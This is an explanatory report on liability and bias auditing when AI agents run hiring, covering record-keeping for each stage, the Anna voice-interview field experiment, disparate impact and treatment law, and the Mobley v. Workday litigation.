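# Liability and Bias Auditing When an AI Agent Runs an Entire Hiring Process

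## How an AI agent runs a hiring process, and the legal terms needed to judge it

A hiring agent is an AI system that writes the job advert, sets the pay range, looks for applicants, screens and interviews them, ranks them, makes offers and sends rejections. Older recruiting software handled one step at a time, such as matching keywords or scoring a resume, and a recruiter took over from there. A hiring agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It keeps track of each applicant's case, uses tools such as email and job boards, and chooses its own next step. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruiting AI, similarly reserves the term "recruiting agent" for systems that adapt their next steps to what they find.

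Up to three organisations are involved in such a system. The employer uses the agent to hire people, the vendor builds or sells the hiring software, and the model provider supplies the general-purpose language model the software runs on. Colorado's statute uses "deployer" for the employer and "developer" for the vendor. Legislation uses several names for the software (AEDT, ADMT, automated-decision system), and this report uses "automated decision tool" for all of them.

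The word "agent" has two meanings in this report. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for an employer with delegated authority and may be liable for doing so. A staffing firm that screens applicants for a client is one example. An AI hiring agent is software, so nobody can sue it, but the vendor that runs it may well be a legal agent. A US federal court let a discrimination case against the software company Workday go ahead on that theory.

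### From job description to rejection

The hiring agent starts by turning a manager's request into a job description, and in doing so decides which qualifications are required and which are only preferred. Zhao and Wei work through an invented search for a senior engineer in which multilingual work is a preference and the location is still undecided. They warn that a system can turn either one into a requirement without anyone noticing. Applicants who don't meet it are then eliminated several steps later, even though nobody chose to require it. It is worth keeping every version of the request, along with the manager's approval of the required criteria.

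The hiring agent then sets the minimum and maximum pay, using market data, the employer's instructions or whatever the language model learned in training. Unless the employer saves those inputs, only the two figures will remain on record. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a recruitment firm in the Philippines where recruiters check whether an applicant's salary expectations fit the range on offer. A low maximum can therefore rule people out before anyone negotiates.

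Advertising and sourcing determine who can be considered for a job. Advertising means choosing the job boards and the wording of the ad, and sourcing means searching through profiles and writing to people who have not applied. An agent can easily log its search queries, its ad placements and the people it found, but this log doesn't show whom the search missed. No later step adds those people to the pool. Zhao and Wei point out that even very good ranking cannot help a qualified candidate who never entered it.

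Screening removes applicants in bulk. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual sequence in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026): the software looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, scores the application, and may reject it if the score is below a set threshold, before a recruiter can review it. Many employers first ask yes/no questions about the right to work or a required qualification. The ICO's *Key findings* records that recruiters call these "kill questions". Scores can rest on odd things, such as how much detail people give in the online form, which the Philippine firm uses to compute an "engagement score". It screens out remote applicants who fall below a cut-off. An auditor needs the answers, the score, the threshold in force that day and the version of the model.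 The auditor also needs to know whether the system treated a blank as "no" or as "unknown", since Zhao and Wei single out silently converting missing information into a negative as a typical failure.

In a voice interview, speech recognition software turns the applicant's words into text, a language model writes the reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The hiring agent decides which follow-up questions to ask and when to stop. The interview leaves an audio file and a transcript, the most detailed record of any step in the hiring process. Both are worth keeping because if the software mishears an accent, the transcript may show a poor answer where the applicant gave a good one.

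The agent ranks the remaining applicants, and their order matters because places are limited. The record of this step is the full ranked list, including everyone below the cutoff. Zhao and Wei propose that the system mark each criterion for each applicant as supported, contradicted or unknown, and cite the evidence. The hiring agent then decides who gets an offer, what pay to offer within the range, and how much to raise it if the applicant asks for more. The messages document these decisions, provided the employer keeps them for applicants who didn't negotiate as well as those who did.

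Applicants are often rejected without any identifiable moment of decision. An applicant falls below a threshold or the places fill up, and the applicant receives a template email or no reply. A usable log records the step at which the applicant was rejected, the date, the rule that applied and whether any person opened the file.

The employer has to save all this at the time, because running the system again is not a reliable way to reconstruct a disputed rejection. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently across attempts. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared a single call to a language model with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the candidate and one for the employer. The two procedures could pass similar numbers of applications without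 passing the same ones, and some selections did not recur in a fresh run. The study used resumes constructed from a single collection of job postings, so it does not show how often this happens to real applicants.

### Who sees the decision

Zhao and Wei grade a system's permissions by whether it may observe (P0), recommend (P1), prepare an action for someone's approval (P2), or execute the action itself (P3). They are right to code authority over the employment decision separately, because a system can phone and interview applicants with nobody listening (P3) while a person still decides whom to hire.

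Some hiring software only scores candidates, giving a recruiter a number or a ranked list. Software that acts on approval drafts the rejection or offer and holds it until someone clicks to approve it. In an unreviewed process, the hiring agent's output takes effect without a person seeing the individual decision, although someone may have set the threshold and someone may look at the monthly totals.

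Which of these an employer has depends on what its staff do in practice, and the product brochure is an unreliable guide to that. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green files and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated decisions, whether or not the manager clicks to confirm them. The specialists who designed the scoring don't count as human involvement in these decisions, because they did that work long before any of these candidates applied. Human review counts only when a person with the information, time and authority to change the decision reconsiders it.

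In the red, amber and green case, a person considered every successful candidate, so an employer that looks back only over its hires will find human judgement behind each one. All the unreviewed decisions were rejections. Whether the agent acted autonomously therefore has to be established for each decision, starting with the rejections.

### How far deployment has gone by late 2026

Unreviewed rejection appears to be fairly common, and unreviewed hiring is still a curiosity.

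The clearest case of an AI agent running an entire hiring process comes from Andon Labs, a startup that has AI systems run small real businesses. At its shop in San Francisco, an AI called Luna wrote the job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to a phone interview and made offers to a handful, according to Good Morning America. Luna hired two full-time workers, and Andon Labs is their formal employer. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead AI at a café run by the company's software also posted listings, screened resumes, interviewed by phone and extended offers, "all autonomously". Luna's case shows that current systems can run the whole process, but 20 interviews are far too few to judge whether they do it fairly.

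Most commercial products stop at a shortlist, however they are marketed. LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2 on 1 October 2026 and says that more than 20,000 companies use its agentic hiring tools. The product finds, rates and pre-screens candidates, and recruiters decide whom to contact. LinkedIn promotes it with the claim that recruiters find qualified matches while reviewing 83% fewer profiles. If that is right, recruiters no longer read a great many profiles they would once have opened, even though they still decide whom to contact.

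The better evidence on rejection comes from the UK, where the ICO interviewed or otherwise took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Most of them believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. The tension between speed and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. The employers came forward voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

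American figures are weaker on this point. *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact* (Michelle, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of US job seekers had at some time been rejected without speaking to an interviewer. A recruiter can also reject someone after reading a resume, without speaking to them, so people are wrong to take such numbers as proof that machines did the rejecting. Applicants do seem to care whether a person or a machine decides. *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers data on 2,832 job seekers from the hiring-software vendor Greenhouse, in which candidates would accept AI interviews on condition of human review and clear rules.

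Zhao and Wei reviewed 40 works and found none that establishes that it is safe to let software make the final hiring choice.

### The "Anna" experiment

The strongest evidence about handing a whole hiring step to AI concerns interviewing. Jabarian and Henkel ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a Philippine firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff for large American and European clients. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, and 67,056 of those applications were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an AI voice interviewer called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. Anna used the recruiters' interview guide. It told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision.

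| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The 12% increase is about one extra offer per hundred applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in their September 2026 revision that the people hired were no less productive. The most likely explanation is that Anna's interviews were more thorough, covering an average of 6.8 of 14 possible topics, compared with 5.5 in the recruiters' interviews. Of the applicants who had the choice, 78% picked the AI.

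Human recruiters made every hiring decision in all three groups, using the recording, the transcript and a standardised test. They knew which interviews Anna had conducted, and scored those applicants higher than the ones they had interviewed themselves. The experiment therefore tested AI interviewing followed by human judgement, and is not evidence for a hiring agent that decides alone. The average gains also don't show whether every demographic group benefited. Applicants interviewed by Anna reported gender discrimination less often (3.30% against 5.98%), but this measures their perception, and only 14% of the people invited completed the survey. An auditor would be at least as interested in the failed interviews. In 5% of interviews, the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and in 7% the system broke down. The headline result would not show whether these failures affected some applicants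 more than others, such as older people or those with a speech impairment.

There are two further reasons for caution. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, although the firm had no part in the analysis. Jabarian also suggests, in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

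US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability, as when an employer instructs its hiring agent to skip applicants over 50. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately screens out a protected group and that the needs of the job do not justify. For example, a hiring agent might mark applicants down for gaps in employment. This criterion does not mention sex, but if more women than men have taken time out to raise children, it will screen out more women, and the employer will have to show that an unbroken work history matters for the job.

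A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50% of one group and 30% of another pass the resume screen, the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. To reach 0.8 here, the second group would need a selection rate of 40%.

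The ratio is only a sign, partly because it ignores how many people applied. With ten applicants in each group, pass rates of 50% and 30% mean that five people passed in one group and three in the other. If those eight passes were distributed at random among the twenty applicants, the groups' pass rates would differ by at least that much about 65% of the time. With a thousand applicants in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the same ratio of 0.6, and the next question is whether the job requires what the screen selects for.

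An outcome audit calculates these ratios from what happened to real applicants. A paired audit submits applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the results. An outcome audit requires knowing how many people from each group reached the stage. That number is easy to get for a resume screen or an interview, but it is usually unavailable for advertising and sourcing because nobody has a list of the qualified people who never saw the advert.

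## Proving discrimination when no person made the decision

A rejected applicant in the United States can sue for disparate treatment, which depends on the employer's reason for the rejection, or for disparate impact, which depends on how the employer's methods affected a group. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age (the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, or ADEA, for people aged 40 and over) and disability (the Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA). When an AI agent rejected the applicant, there may be no reason to find, so most claims will depend on disparate impact. The federal government has been trying to eliminate that theory since 2025.

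### Intent without a decision-maker

Discrimination is easier to prove when the software applies a written rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022. According to the EEOC (2023), the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result. One of them in effect ran a paired audit. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that the software rejected this applicant at once, then offered an interview after the applicant applied again about a day later with an application that was identical except for a more recent date of birth.

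iTutorGroup paid $365,000. The consent decree in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023) bars it from screening by age or sex, and from asking for a date of birth before making an offer. The decree contains no admission and no findings. The company denied everything and argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the ADEA does not cover, so the case set no precedent. Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm, objects to press reports that called it an AI case, since the complaint described only a cut-off applied to a date-of-birth field. That is correct, and it's why intent was so easy to allege. If the EEOC was right, somebody chose the numbers 55 and 60, and it makes no difference that nobody looked at the applications afterwards.

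An instruction in a prompt to skip applicants over 50 should count in the same way, since it is a rule written in English instead of code. "Find someone who will fit in with a young team" is vaguer, but these are still the employer's words, and a plaintiff's lawyer will show them to a jury. Deliberately using a proxy for a protected trait is no safer. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) recounts a hypothetical from the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a hiring-software company, in which a vendor secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The vendor in that example clearly intends to discriminate, but the employers using the tool do not.

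Disparate treatment is hard to establish when nobody wrote the preference into the system. Suppose a language model scores a resume lower when the name suggests that the applicant is Black, and neither the employer nor the vendor knows. The argument that this is disparate treatment starts from the statute's text. Title VII, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" race. Since 1991, a plaintiff has needed to show only that race was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also played a part. (That provision does not cover age.) If changing the name changes the result, race was literally a cause of the result.

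The argument against a disparate treatment claim is that courts have long required a discriminatory motive. A language model has no motive in the legal sense, and the employer's own motive was to fill a job. In *Mobley*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims of intentional race and age bias and let most of the disparate impact claims proceed. That ruling covered one complaint, and a plaintiff with paired audit results might do better. Still, relying on disparate treatment alone in a case about an unexplained preference would be rash.

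If an employer learns from an audit that its hiring agent marks down Black applicants and keeps using the agent unchanged, a court can look for discriminatory intent in the reasons and emails of the people who made that choice. Statistics can also help prove intent, particularly where plaintiffs allege a pattern of discrimination across many decisions.

### Disparate impact in three steps

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and nobody had shown that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, with a burden of proof that shifts from the applicant to the employer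 and back.

The applicant must first show that "a particular employment practice" causes a disparity. General complaints about the makeup of a workforce don't qualify. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that it was not enough to show that an Alaskan salmon cannery's unskilled workers were mostly non-white and its other staff mostly white. A claim that "the AI is biased" will probably fail for the same reason, but a claim that the resume screen passed 50% of men and 30% of women identifies a practice. A rejected applicant doesn't know these figures and has to get them from the employer or vendor during the lawsuit. If the employer can show that the practice did not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

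Otherwise the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 federal rules that contain the four-fifths rule, recognise three ways to do so:

- *Criterion validity*: data show that scores predict performance at work.
- *Content validity*: the test is a sample of the job, such as a coding exercise for a programmer.
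- *Construct validity*: the test measures a trait, and the trait matters for the job.

The words "for the position in question" are a problem for an employer that uses one general-purpose model to screen both warehouse workers and accountants, because evidence about one job is of little use for the other. The model can write a fluent reason for each rejection, but a reason that sounds sensible is no evidence that high scorers do the job better. Even the retention figures from the Anna experiment would fall short, since they compare groups of applicants and don't show that a higher score predicts a better employee. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Because the employer has the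 burden of proof here, being unable to explain the score mainly hurts the employer.

Even if the employer proves all this, an applicant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that serves the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For a written exam, this meant finding or designing another exam. With a hiring agent, an expert can rerun the same applications with a lower threshold, or without the penalty for career gaps, and count who passes. The expert needs to do several runs because scores can vary between attempts. This should make an alternative much easier to prove, provided the court gives the applicant's expert access to the system. The alternative can't use separate cut-offs or adjusted scores for each race or sex, because Title VII bans both.

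### One practice or several

Title VII normally requires applicants to challenge each practice separately, but if they can show that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Suppose a hiring agent has three stages and women's impact ratio is 0.85 at each. No stage falls below four-fifths, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. An applicant would therefore have a stronger case against the whole process than against any single stage.

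The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair overall result does not excuse an unfair stage in the selection process. Connecticut had given a written test to staff seeking permanent posts as welfare supervisors. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had been doing the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued. About a month before trial, the state promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the white candidates (13.5%), and argued that this result was a complete defence.

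The employer lost by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on the part of Title VII that forbids classifying applicants in ways that tend to deprive "any individual" of opportunities. The majority reasoned that the four employees had lost their chance to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. Justice Powell replied in dissent that plaintiffs who prove their case with group statistics can hardly object when the employer answers with group statistics. The majority's rule is the law, though Powell's objection has some force, and the majority itself conceded in a footnote that a different clause of Title VII, read alone, might have supported looking only at the overall result.

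The rule applies to a hiring agent with a pass/fail screen. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the resume screen passes 500 men and 300 women, and the agent then makes 60 offers to each group. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 6%. The women who failed the screen can still challenge it, citing its impact ratio of 0.6, and the employer will have to show that the screen is job-related.

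The answer is less clear when there is no such screen. A hiring agent might read every application, ask some applicants a follow-up question, reorder its list based on their answers, go back to the resumes, and finally return ten names. An applicant could reasonably argue that this is one inseparable practice. The employer might respond that anyone can delete a criterion from the prompt, rerun the process and measure the difference. The applicant's best reply is that deleting a criterion also changes which questions the agent asks and whom it asks, so the difference doesn't isolate that criterion's effect.

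If the applicant wins that argument, the final total becomes the main evidence, and an employer with a fair total will probably win. Powell suggested the same about processes that weigh several measures together without a pass/fail barrier. Courts have not settled how any of this applies to a language model.

Some hiring processes have distinct stages that nobody can analyse separately because the employer did not save the scores or thresholds. The statute does not distinguish between a process that is inseparable by nature and one that has become so through poor record-keeping, so an applicant has a decent argument for treating the process as a single practice. The employer would then have to justify the whole process, including stages that did no harm, because it could no longer show which ones those were.

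### Age claims by people who were never hired

The iTutorGroup case was about disparate treatment, and the ADEA clearly protects applicants from that. Whether it also protects them from disparate impact depends on where they sue.

The federal appeals courts for the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) and the Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia), each sitting as a full court, have held that rejected applicants can't bring age-based impact claims. The dispute is about how the ADEA's wording differs from Title VII's. Title VII forbids an employer to limit, segregate or classify "his employees or applicants for employment" in harmful ways. Congress added the reference to applicants in 1972. The matching clause of the ADEA still mentions only "his employees", although it goes on to protect "any individual" from losing opportunities.

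In *Mobley* in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin took the opposite view, that the ADEA covers applicants (HR Dive, 2026). Workday had pointed out that Congress tried and failed to amend the ADEA to cover them. Lin answered that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments based on failed bills. Workday also argued that a 2017 decision from the same California court, which favoured applicants, was no longer valid after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' obligation to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Lin held that the 2017 decision had not depended on such deference, and that courts may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. She was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that the ADEA covers applicants.

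A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and two full appeals courts have ruled the other way. For now, a 58-year-old whom a hiring agent rejects can bring an impact claim under the ADEA in San Francisco but not in Chicago or Atlanta. The employer also has an easier defence than under Title VII, since it need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Disability, and having nobody to ask

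An applicant can bring a disability claim without showing that a group was disadvantaged. The ADA forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, even one individual because of a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also requires the employer to make reasonable accommodation for a qualified applicant's known limitations, unless this would cause undue hardship. An applicant with a stammer whose voice interview the software could not process can therefore have a good claim even if an outcome audit finds no disparity between groups.

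Accommodation normally begins with a conversation. An applicant who stammers, for example, tells the recruiter and asks to answer in writing. When the interviewer is software, the applicant may be able to make that request only to the software. If the software scores the request as a poor answer to the interview question, the employer has denied the accommodation and penalised the applicant for asking. The employer would also struggle to argue that it didn't know about the limitation, because the request is in its own transcript. The obvious precaution is to give every applicant a way to reach a named person outside the system, and to pause any deadline while that person deals with the request.

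Before making an offer, an employer using a hiring agent may ask whether an applicant needs an accommodation for the hiring process, but not whether the applicant has a disability. A language model that chooses its own follow-up questions could easily break this rule by asking about a year missing from a resume when the applicant spent that year in cancer treatment.

Applicants also find it hard to say what the software did to them. In March 2026, Lin dismissed the disability claim of one *Mobley* plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint contained no facts about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but she allowed the plaintiff to amend the complaint. The new complaint alleges that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Workday denies the plaintiffs' allegations and says it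 does not train its tools to use or identify disability or other protected traits.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. The EEOC deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI selection tools. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the agency also stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

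The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, makes the legal case for retreating from disparate-impact liability in its 9 June opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid them. Its example is New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The office argues that, to keep Title VII constitutional, courts should treat disparate impact only as a way of exposing likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that tests and background checks are job-related. The applicant would have to prove that an alternative is equally effective,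 taking cost into account.

The office's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent. The office replies that this finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 text, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related. But the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in much the same way in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), so the office's reading could prevail. If it does, claims about hiring agents will be among those it weakens most, because a preference that a model picked up in training without anyone knowing is hard to present as likely intentional discrimination. The opinion does not extend to age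 claims, because the Constitution does not treat age classifications with the same suspicion as racial ones.

The office calls the Uniform Guidelines unlawful but notes that they are still in effect. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring, removed them from its regulations by an interim rule that took effect on 31 July 2026. *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, by the law firm NT Lakis, expects little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC's own repeal matters more to them, and it was still incomplete in October, when the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The same month, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record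 guidance*). That vote is relevant to any hiring agent that runs background checks.

### Private suits and Illinois HB 3773

The 1991 text of Title VII is still law. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face disparate impact claims, because the opinion lacks the force of law, and that defendants will now use its arguments. *Mobley* and *Harper v. Sirius XM* are both continuing. In *Harper*, a Michigan case listed in Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the plaintiff alleges that AI-powered applicant software perpetuated racial bias. Even before the executive order, the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI. But applicants have lost an agency that would investigate an employer's records for them and that filed a brief supporting Mobley.

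State law can allow disparate-impact claims even if federal courts stop recognizing them. Illinois HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act effective 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination. The law covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and does not require proof of intent. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI for these purposes, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class.

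Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where a rejected applicant can't bring an age-based impact claim under the ADEA. The state's Human Rights Act covers age, so HB 3773, which amends it, may give that applicant another way to bring a claim. An employer could object that this statute also refers to "employees" and so excludes applicants, but the objection is weaker here because a ban on discriminatory AI in recruitment would do very little if it left out applicants. The amendment doesn't set out a three-step test like Title VII's, so it is unclear what an Illinois employer must prove to justify a disparity.

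## How responsibility is divided between employer, vendor and model provider

An employer is responsible for a discriminatory hiring process even if another company's software makes every decision. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), the leading ruling on hiring software, relies on the Supreme Court's 1978 remark that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by "delegating discriminatory programs to corporate shells".

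Under a provision of Connecticut's SB 5 in force since 1 October 2026, an employer's use of an automated decision tool is "not a defense to a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, a law firm's blog). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. That seems too strong, because the defence the provision rules out was already weak. The provision will still save applicants some argument, and employers that have tested their tools for bias can still offer that testing as evidence.

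An applicant can sue the employer without suing the vendor. The plaintiff in *Harper v. Sirius XM*, a Michigan race discrimination case, is suing the employer over its applicant software. This is harder for someone rejected by a hundred different employers, because each has its own jobs and reasons, and the only thing they visibly have in common is the software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, the software vendor, for roughly this reason.

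### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. According to his complaint, he applied for more than 100 jobs, starting in 2017, at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

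Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley had not alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or some mixture. Much of the case since has depended on that question. Lin let him amend the complaint, and he then argued that Workday was the employers' legal agent.

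In July 2024, Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes define this as a business that regularly procures employees for an employer. Lin interpreted procuring employees as finding them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself before he reached Workday's platform. The EEOC had supported Mobley on this point, arguing that screening and referral are "classically associated with employment agencies", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

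Lin accepted the legal agent theory. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Several federal appeals courts had already held that a third party can be liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. In one of those cases, the third party administered a retirement plan that paid men more than women. Deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance to an interview is such a function, and Lin saw no reason it should matter that software performed it. Otherwise, she reasoned, the plan's administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

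Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers answerable for their agents without making the agents themselves liable. It relied on a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised the point too late and was wrong anyway. An employer closely controls its supervisors and is liable for what they do, so suing them adds little, whereas a vendor may know things about its tool that the employer does not. In her hypothetical about historically Black colleges, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was. The Ninth Circuit decision did not deal with outside companies, so an appeals court could still disagree with Lin.

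Under Lin's reasoning, most software companies would not count as legal agents, because their programs do not participate in deciding whom to hire. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the company that makes the spreadsheet software nor the email provider that carries the rejections is a legal agent. The distinction is harder to apply to much of the software that falls between these tools and an AI hiring agent. A filter that removes applicants without a nursing licence is close to a spreadsheet, but a model that reads the whole resume and judges how well it fits the job is not.

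In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join an age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies a low standard, close to asking whether the allegations are plausible, and certification only means that people receive a notice and can opt in. Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates and that its customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Lin answered with Workday's own statements that it offered "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" and that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares a resume with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". At this stage, it did not matter how much weight each employer gave the score, because the plaintiffs' alleged injury is having to compete on an unequal footing.

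The collective consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have either reached the employer or been an automatic rejection. Lin excluded applicants whom the software screened purely on criteria the employer had chosen, because Workday's role there is like that of a company supplying a spreadsheet. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in this period and warned that hundreds of millions of people might come forward, but just over 15,000 had done so by November 2026.

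The case grew again in June 2026, when Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, including from people who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. She reasoned that Workday allegedly took part in the misconduct "from its California headquarters" (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). Workday had argued that it could not be liable under the act where its customer was not. Lin disagreed because an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She also let the cancer survivor with asthma proceed with the amended disability claim. Workday had disputed only whether the plaintiff could add the new allegations, so the court has not yet decided whether they amount to discrimination. Workday did have a late claim on behalf of Asian American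 applicants removed. In July, Lin refused to let the company appeal early in the dispute over age-based impact claims (Mealey's, 2026, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, which could include people who never signed up. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says it only supplies software and did not itself reject anyone. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to determine job by job whether Workday acted as a legal agent. Two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure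 them. Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them.

According to the court's orders, the plaintiffs argue that these differences don't matter because one recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage wherever employers used it. They point to applicants who were rejected hundreds of times across many industries, and to rejection emails that arrived in the middle of the night.

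Workday has a decent reply to the argument that a hundred rejections must be the software's doing. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the argument, but it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. To show that, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants advance with a feature on and with it off.

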